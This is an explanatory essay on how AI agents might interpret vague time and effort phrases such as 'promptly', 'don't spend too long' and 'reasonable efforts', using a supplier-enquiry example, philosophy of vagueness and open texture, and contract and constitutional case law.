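# How AI agents interpret vague time and effort terms in instructions

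## What time and effort terms leave open

People who delegate work often limit it with words instead of numbers. They ask for an answer "promptly", require "reasonable efforts", or add "don't spend too long on it". Such phrases have long been common in contracts and offices, and the person who receives one usually judges the amount from experience. People now give the same phrases to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as web search, email and databases, and the agents have to judge the amount too. Nobody appears to have tested how agents interpret these exact phrases in delegated tasks against what people take them to mean, so most of the evidence comes from related work in contract law, research on vague words, and experiments on how language models handle amounts, clocks and effort.

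Suppose that on the morning of the 12th, a purchasing manager at a small manufacturer types to an AI agent, "Find out promptly whether our supplier can deliver before the 20th, and don't spend too long on it." The agent can read the company's order records, search the web and send email. The manager is its principal, the person or organisation that an agent, human or AI, acts for.

The only number in the sentence is the supplier's deadline. The manager has not said whether the agent should drop another job to start on this one. It is also unclear when the agent should report. The agent may find an estimated dispatch date in the order record within a minute, while a confirmation from the supplier may take until tomorrow. It could send the estimate now, wait for the confirmation, or do both. It could stop at the order record, or go on to check the supplier's website and the carrier's notices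 and write to someone in the supplier's sales office. If that person has not replied by late afternoon, the agent could write again or give up and tell the manager.

Time and effort terms also leave open what to count. "Promptly" most naturally limits delay, the time between the request and the answer, while "don't spend too long" most naturally limits work. An agent that waits overnight for an email has a long delay but does almost no work, and one that runs fifty web searches in parallel does a lot of work with very little delay. Work could be measured in minutes, money, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), or the manager's attention, which the agent uses up whenever it asks a question or sends four pages where two lines would do. Saving on one of these can mean using too much of another.

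### Vagueness, open texture and ambiguity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the widely shared definition that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. For example, an answer 15 minutes after the request is prompt and one on the 19th is not, but somewhere in between, perhaps around the next morning, competent speakers start to hesitate and disagree.

A vague word still carries information. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats "tall" as "taller than *t*", where *t* is a threshold that the word leaves open. A listener who learns that someone is tall does not rule out any height, but puts more probability on the greater ones. "Promptly" should similarly lead an agent to choose a shorter delay than it otherwise would have, even though the word sets no particular deadline. The same entry notes that words such as "intelligent" also leave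 open which qualities matter and how to weigh them. So does "too long", which could refer to minutes, money, tokens or attention.

Vague words also give rise to the ancient paradox of the heap. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then taking grains one at a time should eventually leave a heap of a single grain. Agents can face the same problem because they work in small steps. One more search never seems to turn a reasonable amount of work into too much, and an agent that reasons this way after every search will never stop. It needs a stopping point, but the words don't give it one, and any exact point it picks will be a little arbitrary.

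Open texture, an idea the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945, is a different gap. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if, in some possible case, neither its established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, and a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Past use of "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle whether they apply, because nobody had such things in mind. He wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." People can make "tall" more precise by agreeing that it starts at 1.835 metres, but they cannot agree in advance on every case that might turn up. How the two ideas relate is still disputed, and Ben-Yami argues that Waismann is wrong to treat open texture as the possibility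 of vagueness.

Open texture often shows when something that speakers took for granted stops being true. In an example that Shapiro and Roberts borrow from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, "mother" caused no trouble while the woman who produced the ovum, the woman who carried the child and the woman who raised it were normally the same person. Technology then made it possible for them to be different people. AI agents arguably create a similar problem for "spend too long", a phrase people learned to use about human workers, for whom hours on the clock, labour and cost mostly rise together. If an agent runs fifty searches in two minutes at a cost of several dollars, past use of the phrase does not settle whether it spent too long. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers usually respond by deciding the new case, letting the word take on several senses, or coining new terms. Engineers have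 already adopted separate terms for wall-clock time (time as measured by a clock outside the agent) and token budgets.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea of open texture into the theory of law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart traces the difficulty to two human limits, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. The people who wrote the ban did not foresee the toy car, so they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than children's play. Whoever applies the rule has to compare the toy with the plain cases and then, in effect, choose whether the ban covers it.

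The manager is in the same position as Hart's legislators. Suppose the agent learns that the supplier can send half the order by the 18th, and that a firm answer about the rest will take another day of correspondence. The manager may have no view yet on whether that day is worth it. So the principal may have no number in mind for the agent to recover. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, points out that Hart counted open texture as an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in situations its makers could not foresee.

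Ambiguity is easier to deal with. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bat" does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011). One question usually settles which meaning the speaker intended, whereas "Which *promptly* do you mean?" has no short list of answers. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does class vagueness as a form of ambiguity, but adds that the possible readings of a vague word lie close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", while the two meanings of "bat" have nothing to do with each other.)

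Many of the gaps in the manager's request are omitted details rather than vague or ambiguous words. Someone with three sisters who announces a visit to "one of my sisters" has used clear words but left out which sister. Similarly, the manager didn't say how many sources to check or, if the company buys the part from two firms, which one "our supplier" is. The reader is still expected to fill such gaps correctly. A customer who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked will complain if a restaurant serves it raw, but not if a butcher sells it that way.

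### Rules and standards

The manager could have written a rule, such as "Report by noon and check at most three sources," which fixes the limits in advance. "Promptly" is a standard, which leaves the limit to judgment. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) illustrates the difference with a spill on a grocery store's floor. The law requires the store to take reasonable care under the circumstances, not to clean up the spill within a fixed time such as three minutes.

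Applying a phrase like "too long" requires an evaluation, which applying an ordinary vague word like "bald" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* illustrates this kind of standard by contrasting a speed limit with a ban on careless driving. Lawmakers use the ban because careless behaviour is too varied for any single measurement, and a driver who wants to comply has to work out what care people on the road owe one another. Ronald Dworkin concluded that such abstract terms are not vague at all. The entry replies that they are still open to heap-style reasoning, in which tiny changes add up with no clear cutoff, since no theory of careless driving can identify which molecule of rubber lost from a tyre makes the driving careless. Similarly, an agent told not to take "too long" has to consider what the answer is for and what else the time could be used for, and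 even a good judgment will leave a margin in which nobody could fault one more search or one fewer.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, bases the choice between a rule and a standard on whether a norm gets its content before or after people act, and on who bears the effort. Rules usually take more effort to write than standards but less to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the person who later judges what was done. Suppose exact limits take the manager ten extra minutes to draw up, and each task given under "promptly" takes a minute longer to interpret and check. The exact limits save time overall once the manager hands over more than ten such tasks, but not for a single question about one supplier. Kaplow adds that conduct is more likely to match a rule than a standard that gets its content afterwards, provided people can easily find out how the rule applies to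 them.

That calculation leaves out the harm done by rules that fit badly. A twenty-minute limit could cut the agent off a minute before the supplier replies, or allow twenty minutes of work when the first look at the order record gave the answer. Kaplow separates this problem from the question of when a limit is set, which is helpful because a limit set in advance can still be detailed. "Ten minutes for routine orders, two hours if the production line depends on the part" is a less crude rule, so the objection that numbers are too blunt applies mostly to simple rules.

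Hart's rough test is that rules suit conduct in which one feature, such as the killing of a person, nearly always outweighs the rest. "Never place an order without my approval" passes this test, but a rule fixing the length of an enquiry would fail it, because the proper length depends on the value of the order, the supplier's record and how soon the company could buy elsewhere. Hart also notes, in discussing negligence, that people who act under a standard may learn what it required only afterwards, from a court. Similarly, an agent told to be prompt may learn what the manager meant only when the manager complains.

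### How an AI agent works

A language model extends text one token at a time. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. The model can only produce text, so developers surround it with a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes messages and runs its steps. In the supplier task, the harness gives the model the manager's request and a list of available tools. The model writes a request to open the order record. The harness opens the record and adds its contents to the text, the model reads the longer text and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness ends the run.

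Much of what looks like the agent's judgment therefore depends on the harness. It determines whether the model's input includes the time of day, whether it includes last week's complaint about a late answer, and whether the agent can pause and resume when an email arrives. Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in how promptly they can act.

Developers often measure an agent's work in tokens, partly because they commonly charge by the token. Token counts are a fair guide to cost but a poor one to delay, because an agent that waits overnight for a reply may use no tokens, while several copies of a model working at once can use a great many in a minute. Some developers also offer a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low and high, that influences how many tokens the model uses to think before it acts. Whoever configures the agent chooses that level, often long before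 the manager types anything. The harness may also impose hard limits, such as a maximum number of steps. The manager's "don't spend too long" therefore applies within settings and limits that someone else chose, and it can conflict with a high effort setting.

### From the words to the behaviour

There are five steps between the manager's instruction and the agent's action. A failure at any of them can make an answer late or skimpy, and the remedies differ. For example, a clock won't correct an agent's belief that "prompt" means within two days, and correcting that belief won't help the agent tell when an hour has passed.

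1. The agent identifies the standard: what the words limit, and against which comparison class, meaning the set of cases that make an amount count as quick, long or reasonable. A human buyer might need half a day for this enquiry and another AI agent five minutes. Patel and colleagues note a further choice in the case of the spill, between how long stores usually take and how long they should take. An agent can go wrong here by treating "promptly" as mere politeness, or by importing the meaning that courts give the word in contracts when the manager had nothing legal in mind.

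2. The agent picks an amount. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, describes this as the point where a vague instruction has to become a concrete action, such as a number passed to a tool. In the supplier task it might be the number of hours to wait before a second email. The choice can also stay implicit, since an agent that stops after four searches has settled on four whether or not it ever wrote the figure down. It may understand the standard and still choose an amount far outside what the manager would accept, or choose the same amount for "promptly" as for "when you get a chance".

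3. The agent tracks time. A limit of one hour is useless to an agent that cannot tell how much of the hour has gone, and a language model has no clock except what the harness supplies. Without one it can overrun a sensible limit while its own account of the work puts it well inside.

4. The agent spends the effort. Some agents will stop at the first plausible web page, and others will go on verifying an answer they already have. Even the right quantity of work can go to the wrong place, as when an agent reads ten pages about the supplier and never writes to the supplier.

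5. The agent handles doubt. It can ask the manager what "too long" means, guess silently, or go ahead and state its assumption. Asking uses up the attention that the manager was trying to save by delegating. A silent guess leaves the manager unable to tell a confirmed date from an estimate. A two-line message at 10:05, giving the dispatch date in the order record and adding that the supplier has yet to confirm it, avoids both problems in this case, though it would not if the manager had to commit to another supplier by 10:30.

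## How courts read "promptly" and "a reasonable time"

Courts have been deciding for well over a century whether people acted "promptly" or within "a reasonable time", and their judgments show in detail how people turn such words into hours and days. The judgments are indirect evidence about AI agents. A judge decides after the fact whether a delay was bad enough for someone to lose a legal right, whereas a manager may be unhappy with a much shorter delay. The judges' method is still useful, because an agent told to be prompt has to weigh much the same facts in advance.

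### A reasonable time as the default

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have enacted with some local changes, uses a reasonable time as the default deadline in sales contracts. New York's version of section 2-309, published in the New York State Senate's *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination* (2014), applies this default to any action under the contract unless the parties or the Code set another time. Section 1-205, in the New York State Senate's *Reasonable Time; Seasonableness* (2014), makes reasonableness depend on the "nature, purpose, and circumstances" of the action. Under section 2-607, a buyer who has accepted goods must tell the seller about a defect within a reasonable time after the buyer discovered it or should have discovered it. A buyer who doesn't do so loses any remedy.

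The UN convention on international sales (CISG) works similarly. Under article 33, which CISG-online's *Art. 33 CISG* reproduces, a seller must deliver on the date or within the period set by the contract, or within a reasonable time if the contract sets neither. Article 39 gives the buyer a reasonable time to report defects, with an outer limit of two years after receiving the goods. The manager's request also combines a fixed date for the supplier with an open time for the agent.

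English law took its approach to "a reasonable time" from a dispute over unloading a ship. According to isurv's *Hick v Raymond & Reid*, a cargo of grain arrived in London under documents that set no date for unloading, and a dockers' strike held up the work. The shipowner sought compensation for the delay, but in *Hick v Raymond and Reid* (1893) the House of Lords found for the firm receiving the grain, which had no control over the strike. The firm had to unload within a time that was reasonable in the circumstances that actually existed, provided it had not caused or contributed to the delay. Lord Herschell observed that there is "no such thing as a reasonable time in the abstract", a remark that a Saskatchewan court was still quoting in 1980, according to Alexi's *When is a bill of lading silent as to the time*.

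The word "actually" matters because a court could instead have asked how long unloading a grain ship ordinarily takes and made the receiver pay for every day beyond that. An American opinion published by Midpage describes an English case in which the judges again preferred the actual circumstances to the ordinary ones, even though the contract called for delivery in the usual and customary manner. The choice matters for an agent because, if the supplier's sales office is closed for a local holiday on the 12th, an answer on the 13th may be prompt by the actual circumstances and late by the ordinary ones.

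Stronger words do not always shorten the time allowed. In *Van Liewen v Hollis Brothers and Co, Ltd, and Others*, a 1919 shipping case, the House of Lords held that phrases such as "with all dispatch" required only reasonable dispatch in the circumstances, unless the contract plainly defined a period. The drafters of the CISG, however, treated "promptly" as stricter than "within a reasonable time". The CISG Advisory Council (2004), a group of legal scholars that publishes opinions on the convention, explains that an earlier uniform law required buyers to report defects "promptly", which it defined as within as short a period as possible in the circumstances. The drafters changed this to "within a reasonable time" when countries with more lenient traditions joined the negotiations. So "promptly" probably means faster than "in a reasonable time", but how much faster depends on the circumstances.

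### How a court counts the days

Disputes over defective goods show in the most detail how courts calculate a reasonable time. A court applying the CISG must decide when the buyer's time began and how much time the buyer had, then compare that with how long the buyer took.

When a notice period starts can matter more than how long it is. The CISG Advisory Council discusses a 1999 German case in which a buyer attached a new grinding device to a paper-making machine, and the device failed nine days later. The buyer suspected its own staff of misusing it. Three weeks after the failure, a customer complained of rust in the paper. Ten days after that, the buyer hired an expert, whose report took two weeks and blamed the device. The buyer notified the seller three days after receiving the report.

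The appeal court counted the notice period from when the device broke, which made the notice late. Germany's Supreme Court disagreed, because the buyer could not yet tell whether a defect or an operating error was to blame. It allowed one week to choose and hire an expert, two weeks for the expert's work, and four weeks to give notice. The buyer gave notice just within those seven weeks. The Council approves of the result but doubts that four weeks should be the normal period for sending a notice once the buyer knows what is wrong.

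Those four weeks were a presumption, a number that a court starts from and then adjusts. Austria's Supreme Court suggested 14 days instead, and a court in Lucerne suggested a month. The case law digest from UNCITRAL (2016), the UN body responsible for the convention, lists many more. The presumptions that run from delivery range from eight days to six weeks, and some courts shorten them sharply for perishable goods.

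The following decisions show that the adjustments can be much larger than the differences between the presumptions. They come from UNCITRAL's digest and CISG-online's *"Reasonable time" by period*, which sorts cases by how long the buyer took.

| Goods | When the buyer gave notice | Decision | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh flowers | After the day of delivery | Too late | Perishable | UNCITRAL |
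| Lemons and tangerines | 12 days after delivery | Too late | Perishable, whether or not cooled | CISG-online |
| Frozen chicken fillets | More than a month after delivery | Too late | Close to expiry, and the buyer had already processed them | CISG-online |
| Frozen fish | Two months after delivery | In time | The buyer had examined them properly after one month | UNCITRAL |
| Industrial machine | Four months after delivery | In time | Not perishable | CISG-online |
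| Production line | Nearly six months after delivery | In time | Complicated, delivered in parts, and the buyer relied on the seller's engineers to use it | CISG-online |
| PVC windows and doors | A year after the buyer knew of the defects | Too late | The buyer had known of the defects throughout | CISG-online |

Courts have also reached different results for the same number of days. In UNCITRAL's lists, some courts accepted notice given four days after delivery and others refused it, and courts were also split on notice given seven days after the buyer learned of the defect. A table that converted "reasonable time" into a number of days would therefore be wrong for many of the cases it was based on.

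Some of this spread comes from judges' habits rather than differences in the goods. The CISG Advisory Council notes that most reported decisions come from countries whose own sales law was strict about notice, and that judges there tended to apply the periods they were used to. The published periods are therefore probably shorter, on the whole, than those in a sample from all the convention's member countries. An agent that learned what "reasonable" means from these decisions would also be biased toward short periods.

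Buyers also lose cases because they lack records. Courts generally make the buyer prove that it gave notice, and UNCITRAL describes claims that failed because the buyer could not show when it had telephoned or whom it had spoken to. An agent can easily avoid this problem if its harness logs when it received the request, wrote to the supplier and reported back.

### The factors, applied to the supplier enquiry

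The purpose of the action usually matters most. Notice of a defect lets the seller inspect the goods, repair or replace them, and claim against its own suppliers, so courts have refused notice that came too late for the seller to check the complaint or fix the problem cheaply. The same reasoning can favour the slower party. In a case about Christmas trees in UNCITRAL's digest, earlier notice would not have let the seller fix the problem, and the court accepted the notice as timely. The manager in the running example presumably wants to know about the supplier so they can buy elsewhere if necessary. If another firm needs five days to deliver, the manager has to order by the 14th to have the part before the 20th. An answer on the 15th would be too late, even if three days sounds reasonable. An answer at noon on the 12th might be no more useful than one at four o'clock that day.

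Information can go out of date quickly, just as fruit can spoil. The dispatch date in the order record may have been correct last week but be wrong today, and a rival firm's spare stock may sell out by the afternoon. If the agent finds that the rival has only one batch left, it should tell the manager at once, even if it has not finished the enquiry.

Courts may allow less time than usual when delay would cause harm. In a case about fish eggs allegedly infected with a virus, the court required notice within as short a period as was practicable, because the seller needed to stop the virus spreading. (Many insurance policies use similar wording, "as soon as practicable.") UNCITRAL also lists a buyer's request for expedited delivery as a reason to expect faster notice from that buyer. In the supplier task, the agent could check whether a production line will stop without the part or stock is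 only running low. It could also check whether the manager paid extra for fast shipping, which would suggest that a day's delay matters.

Custom in a trade can lengthen or shorten the time that counts as prompt or reasonable. If buyers of a particular kind of part normally confirm delivery dates by telephone on the same day, emailing and waiting overnight for a reply is not very prompt. Custom is much less established for how fast an AI agent should answer, so the agent can learn more from what buyers expect of suppliers than from what managers expect of agents.

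Earlier dealings between the same two parties are often better evidence than the custom of a whole trade. Lexplug's *St. Ansgar Mills, Inc. v. Streit* summarises an American case in which a grain merchant took 40 days to deliver written confirmation of an oral sale. The two sides had done business for years and customarily delayed signing. The court declined to rule that 40 days was automatically too long and left the question to a jury. Likewise, if the manager thanked the agent last month for answering a similar question the next morning, that timing is a sensible guess now, unless something in the new request suggests more urgency.

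A party is excused for a delay whose cause was outside its control, as in *Hick*, but only if it did not contribute to that cause. An agent that writes to the right person at 10:05 and hears nothing until the next day has a good excuse. An agent that writes to a general enquiries address when the order record names a contact has helped to cause the delay.

Courts also give some weight to partial reports. In one of UNCITRAL's cases, the buyer of a sick pony kept the seller informed as the pony got worse and sent formal notice immediately after the final diagnosis. The court took the earlier updates into account and held that the notice was in time. The German court in the grinding case accepted a notice that described the symptoms without explaining the cause. The agent's two-line message to the manager, with its unconfirmed dispatch date, would be a similar partial report.

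These laws list factors to consider but don't assign them weights. The answer is easy when the factors agree, as they do for fresh flowers, but the agent has to use its own judgment when they conflict, for instance when a part is urgent but the manager has always been content to wait.

### From a standard to a number

When a standard causes too many disputes, courts sometimes attach a number to it, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). In 1975 the Court had ruled that when police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge must "promptly" decide whether they had good enough grounds. Riverside County in California held these hearings within two days, excluding weekends and holidays, so a person arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. Lower courts disagreed about whether "promptly" allowed such delays. The federal appeals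 court in the case ruled that it did not, because the paperwork after an arrest took no more than 36 hours.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that "prompt" does not mean "immediate". It conceded that the word "has not provided sufficient guidance" and that this had led to federal judges overseeing local jails, so it settled on 48 hours, including weekends. A hearing within 48 hours is normally prompt enough, but the prisoner can still prove that the delay was unreasonable, for example because the police were using the time to look for evidence to justify the arrest. After 48 hours, the government has to prove that an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance caused the delay.

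A limit like this can easily become a target. Riverside usually held its hearings on the last day its policy allowed, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether that was "delay for delay's sake". *In the Wake of the McLaughlin Decision* (Rowe, 1991) describes how Santa Clara County, also in California, used a roster of duty judges to hold hearings within 24 hours of a felony arrest, and often within 8 or 12. The 48 hours was a constitutional limit, and a county that wanted to be prompt in the everyday sense could hold hearings much sooner.

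In dissent, Justice Scalia read "promptly" as raising two questions, namely which activities may delay the hearing and how long those activities take. He thought history had settled the first question and that only arranging for a magistrate could justify a delay. The second was "a function not of the common law but of helicopters and telephones", and he would have set the limit at 24 hours. The majority allowed counties to combine the hearing with other early proceedings, which is slower but saves work. It objected that a 24-hour rule would force many counties to hire more police officers and magistrates.

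The same disagreement could arise over an agent that holds the manager's question until the evening so that it can send all the company's supplier enquiries together. Faster tools shorten the time needed to write an email, but people could still disagree about whether saving money on a batch is an acceptable reason to wait. Adding "don't hold this for a batch" to the instruction would settle the disagreement without specifying a number.

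In English law, a person who wants a court to review a public body's decision must apply "promptly" and in any event within three months. Estates Gazette explains that courts treated these as separate requirements, so some claimants who applied within three months still lost because they had not been prompt. A claimant who waited ten weeks could not be sure the court would hear the case.

In *Uniplex (UK) Ltd v NHS Business Services Authority* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this arrangement for disputes over public contracts. EU law required member states to give disappointed bidders an effective way to challenge a decision. The Court held that a time limit whose length depended on a judge's discretion was "not predictable in its effects", so national courts could not dismiss a bidder's claim for not being brought "promptly". The Court made a similar finding against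 Ireland, whose rule required an application "at the earliest opportunity" and in any event within three months. English judges then extended the reasoning beyond public contracts. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Promptness in judicial review again* (2011) reports two judgments that courts could not reject claims based on EU directives for lack of promptness if the claimants had applied within the three-month limit.

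The objection to *Uniplex* is that a fixed period, although predictable, is wrong for some cases. For notice of defective goods, the CISG Advisory Council rejects any period, "whether 14 days, one month or otherwise", that ignores the circumstances, and says the buyer should sometimes give notice the same day. A strict 14-day limit running from the breakdown would have defeated the claim of the buyer of the grinding device, who did not yet know that the device was to blame. The same limit would let a buyer of cut flowers complain long after anyone could tell whether the flowers had arrived wilted.

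Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends largely on what happens to someone who guesses wrong. A bidder who misjudged "promptly" lost the whole claim, however strong it was, so certainty mattered a great deal. A flexible standard does less damage where the penalty is milder. Article 44 of the CISG softens the penalty for late notice by letting a buyer with a reasonable excuse still reduce the price or claim damages, though not for lost profit. "Promptly" is enough when a manager wants a routine answer, because getting it two hours later than hoped does little harm. If a late answer would stop the production line, the manager has good reason to set a specific time limit.

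An instruction can include both "promptly" and a deadline. Given "promptly, and by noon on the 14th at the latest," an agent knows when the answer stops being useful and that it should still report sooner if possible. The risk is that an agent might read this wording as permission to report at 11:59 on the 14th, much as Riverside habitually waited until the last permitted day.

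## How courts read "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts"

Contracts use phrases such as "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" to set how hard a party must try, whereas words such as "promptly" limit when a party must act. Lawyers call these terms efforts clauses. They oblige a party to try to achieve a result, but not to guarantee it.

Without an efforts clause, a party that fails to do what it promised is generally liable, even if it tried hard. Thau (2021), in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do*, describes an 1874 Minnesota case in which a builder agreed to put up a building on land that turned out to be quicksand. The court held the builder liable even though no building could have stood there, remarking that the builder could have taken on a qualified duty instead of an absolute one. An efforts clause creates that kind of qualified duty. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a case about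 a failed merger, the Delaware Court of Chancery noted that companies usually promise results for things they control and efforts for things that depend on other people.

The manager's request to the AI agent divides in the same way. The agent controls whether it writes to the supplier this morning, so the manager can fairly treat that as an unconditional duty. But the agent can promise only to try to get a firm delivery date, because that depends on someone at the supplier replying.

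### The ladder that lawyers assume

Lawyers who negotiate mergers generally rank efforts clauses by how much they demand. A committee of the American Bar Association has described five levels. The last column of this table suggests what each level might require in the supplier enquiry.

| Phrase | The committee's meaning | Possible equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best efforts | Do essentially everything in the party's power, even at significant cost | Try every contact and source, and pay for information if necessary |
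| Reasonable best efforts | Somewhat less, but possibly still substantial | Try several contacts and chase each of them |
| Reasonable efforts | Nothing beyond what is typical in the circumstances | Check the order record, write to the named contact and follow up once |
| Commercially reasonable efforts | Nothing commercially harmful, such as large unexpected spending | The same, but stop before any unexpected fee |
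| Good faith efforts | Honesty and fair dealing, which the law requires anyway | Make a genuine enquiry and report it truthfully |

*Black's Law Dictionary* also ranks best efforts above reasonable efforts, defining best efforts as leaving no possible route to success untried and reasonable efforts as not necessarily exhausting every possibility. According to Thau, lawyers spend many paid hours arguing over which phrase goes into a contract. Yet most American courts that have considered the question give the phrases much the same meaning.

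### How American courts apply the phrases

In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979), a prominent case on "best efforts", Judge Friendly explains that Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands in 1972 for $4 million plus 50 cents for each barrel it sold over the next six years. Falstaff promised to use its best efforts to "promote and maintain a high volume of sales". It said it lost $22 million on Ballantine over the next three years or so. A new owner took control of Falstaff in 1975, cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000, and closed a depot that supplied small shops and bars around New York. Falstaff also passed up another company's offer to distribute the beer in New York City. By 1976, Ballantine's sales were about 46% below their 1974 level, while sales by all brewers outside the top 15 had fallen about 13%.

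The federal appeals court held that Falstaff had broken its promise. The clause let Falstaff give reasonable weight to its own interests and did not require it to bankrupt itself. But once Falstaff was no longer in danger of insolvency, it had to at least explore ways to slow the decline in Ballantine's volume that would not cause substantial losses. Treating Ballantine as well as its own brands would not have been enough, because Falstaff was free to give up volume for profit on those brands but had promised to pursue volume for Ballantine. The plaintiff only had to show that Falstaff "simply didn't care about Ballantine's volume", without listing the steps Falstaff should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that nothing significant could have helped without financial disaster.

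Hexion, a chemical company, promised to use its "reasonable best efforts" to complete the financing for its purchase of a rival, Huntsman, but then changed its mind about the deal. Mondaq's *Hexion v Huntsman MAC Out and Lessons in Satisfying Closing Conditions* reports that Hexion acted to ensure that the financing would fail. The company built a case that the combined business would be insolvent without first raising the problem with Huntsman's management, which would have cost almost nothing. The Court of Chancery held in 2008 that Hexion had knowingly and intentionally broken its promise. According to Truth on the Market's *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), the court ordered Hexion to carry out all its obligations, including its promised efforts to complete the financing, except the obligation to close the deal.

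The contract in *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017) required two levels of effort. Taft's *"Efforts" Covenants in Delaware Contracts* describes how Energy Transfer Equity (ETE) agreed to merge with Williams, another pipeline company, on condition that ETE's tax lawyers issued a formal opinion. ETE had to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to get the opinion and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. When energy markets fell, ETE wanted to get out of the merger. One of its executives raised a possible tax problem with the lawyers, who eventually decided they could not issue the opinion.

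The Delaware Supreme Court read both phrases as a duty to take "all reasonable steps" to solve problems and complete the deal. In Taft's account, it found that ETE had fallen short by, among other things, neither negotiating the issue directly with Williams nor pressing its lawyers to work more fully with Williams's lawyers. Williams still lost because the lower court had found that ETE's conduct, apart from pointing out the tax problem, did not contribute materially to its lawyers' inability to give the opinion, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand. Chief Justice Strine dissented and thought ETE's delays were revealing. ETE waited 14 days to tell Williams about the problem, which he called a "commercially unreasonable and thus highly suspect period of time", and took 15 days to answer Williams's proposals for fixing it.

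In *Akorn*, a drug maker had agreed to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep running its business in the ordinary way until Fresenius, a healthcare company, bought it. Akorn cancelled regular audits at four sites and told its IT staff not to spend resources on fixing unreliable data. One of its executives knowingly sent the US drug regulator a document based on fabricated data. The Court of Chancery applied the "all reasonable steps" test from *Williams* and held that Akorn had broken its promise, which helped Fresenius withdraw from the purchase. But the court did not blame Akorn for the unexpected destruction of a database and its backup, because the evidence did not show that Akorn's neglect had caused the loss and the clause excused events outside Akorn's control.

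The court also examined the conduct of Fresenius, which had promised "reasonable best efforts" to complete the deal and had made an absolute promise to get antitrust approval. Fresenius chose a plan that would have delayed approval by two months, but dropped it after about a week. The court found that this was a technical breach of the absolute promise, but too minor to matter. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

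These four cases cover three levels of effort clause, but the choice of adjective made little difference in any of them. The judges mainly asked whether the party had ignored sensible steps available to it, and whether it wanted the effort to fail. The decisions are therefore weak evidence about marginal cases, such as one where a party sincerely tried five things but skipped a sixth.

Courts that define "best efforts" more formally also stop well short of requiring every possible effort. A Florida court rejected one party's extreme definition, remarking that it almost seemed to require taking a submachine gun to the other side. Thau sorts the courts' definitions into three groups. A minority equate the phrase with good faith, which makes it redundant because every contract already requires good faith. Others require diligence, and many require all reasonable efforts.

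### The dispute over the ladder

Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, thinks ordinary English is enough to show that the American courts are right. Adams on Contract Drafting's *What the Heck Does "Best Efforts" Mean* gives the example of someone who failed to get Super Bowl tickets despite their "best efforts". Listeners assume that the person did whatever made sense given their finances and enthusiasm, not that they took out a loan to pay a broker's exorbitant price. Adams adds that if "best" demanded more than "reasonable", it would demand unreasonable behaviour, and nobody could tell how unreasonable a party had to be to comply. He doubts that drafters choose carefully among the various phrases. In Adams on Contract Drafting's *Just When I Thought I Was Out*, he blames copying and pasting for the variety and mentions finding nine variants in a single contract.

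Thau agrees that most courts share Adams's view but thinks they are wrong. Judges normally try to give every word of a contract some effect, and the companies in *Williams* presumably had a reason for using two phrases. Thau also argues that a single loose standard makes outcomes harder to predict, so more disputes go to court. Adams found only two American opinions supporting a ladder. Thau cites several more, including one from the District of Columbia's highest court, but concedes that such opinions are a small minority.

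Thau suggests several reasons why lawyers keep negotiating over distinctions that judges ignore. Most contracts never reach a court, and at large firms the lawyers who draft contracts are often not the ones who litigate them. The phrases can also guide the parties themselves, since "best efforts" emphasizes how seriously each side should take a promise. This last reason applies most directly to AI agents. A manager who writes "do your best" about one order and "make a reasonable effort" about another probably wants more work on the first, even if a Delaware judge would treat the two phrases alike.

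English courts treat "best efforts" as more demanding than "reasonable efforts", though the usual word is "endeavours". Thau traces this ranking to a 1911 railway case, which held that a party using its best endeavours must "leave no stone unturned", within reasonable limits on cost. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), a judge suggested a more precise distinction. If several reasonable courses of action are available, "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take one of them, while "best endeavours" probably requires it to take them all.

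That distinction largely answers Adams's point about unreasonable behaviour. An agent that checks the order record, writes to the supplier and telephones the carrier has done more than one that only writes to the supplier, and none of its steps was unreasonable. The distinction disappears in Delaware only because judges there read even "commercially reasonable efforts" as requiring all reasonable steps. Micheletti and Atkins note in *'Reasonable Efforts' Clauses in Delaware* that this formula does not address what happens when a party has several reasonable alternatives. They suggest that a contract could say any one of them is enough.

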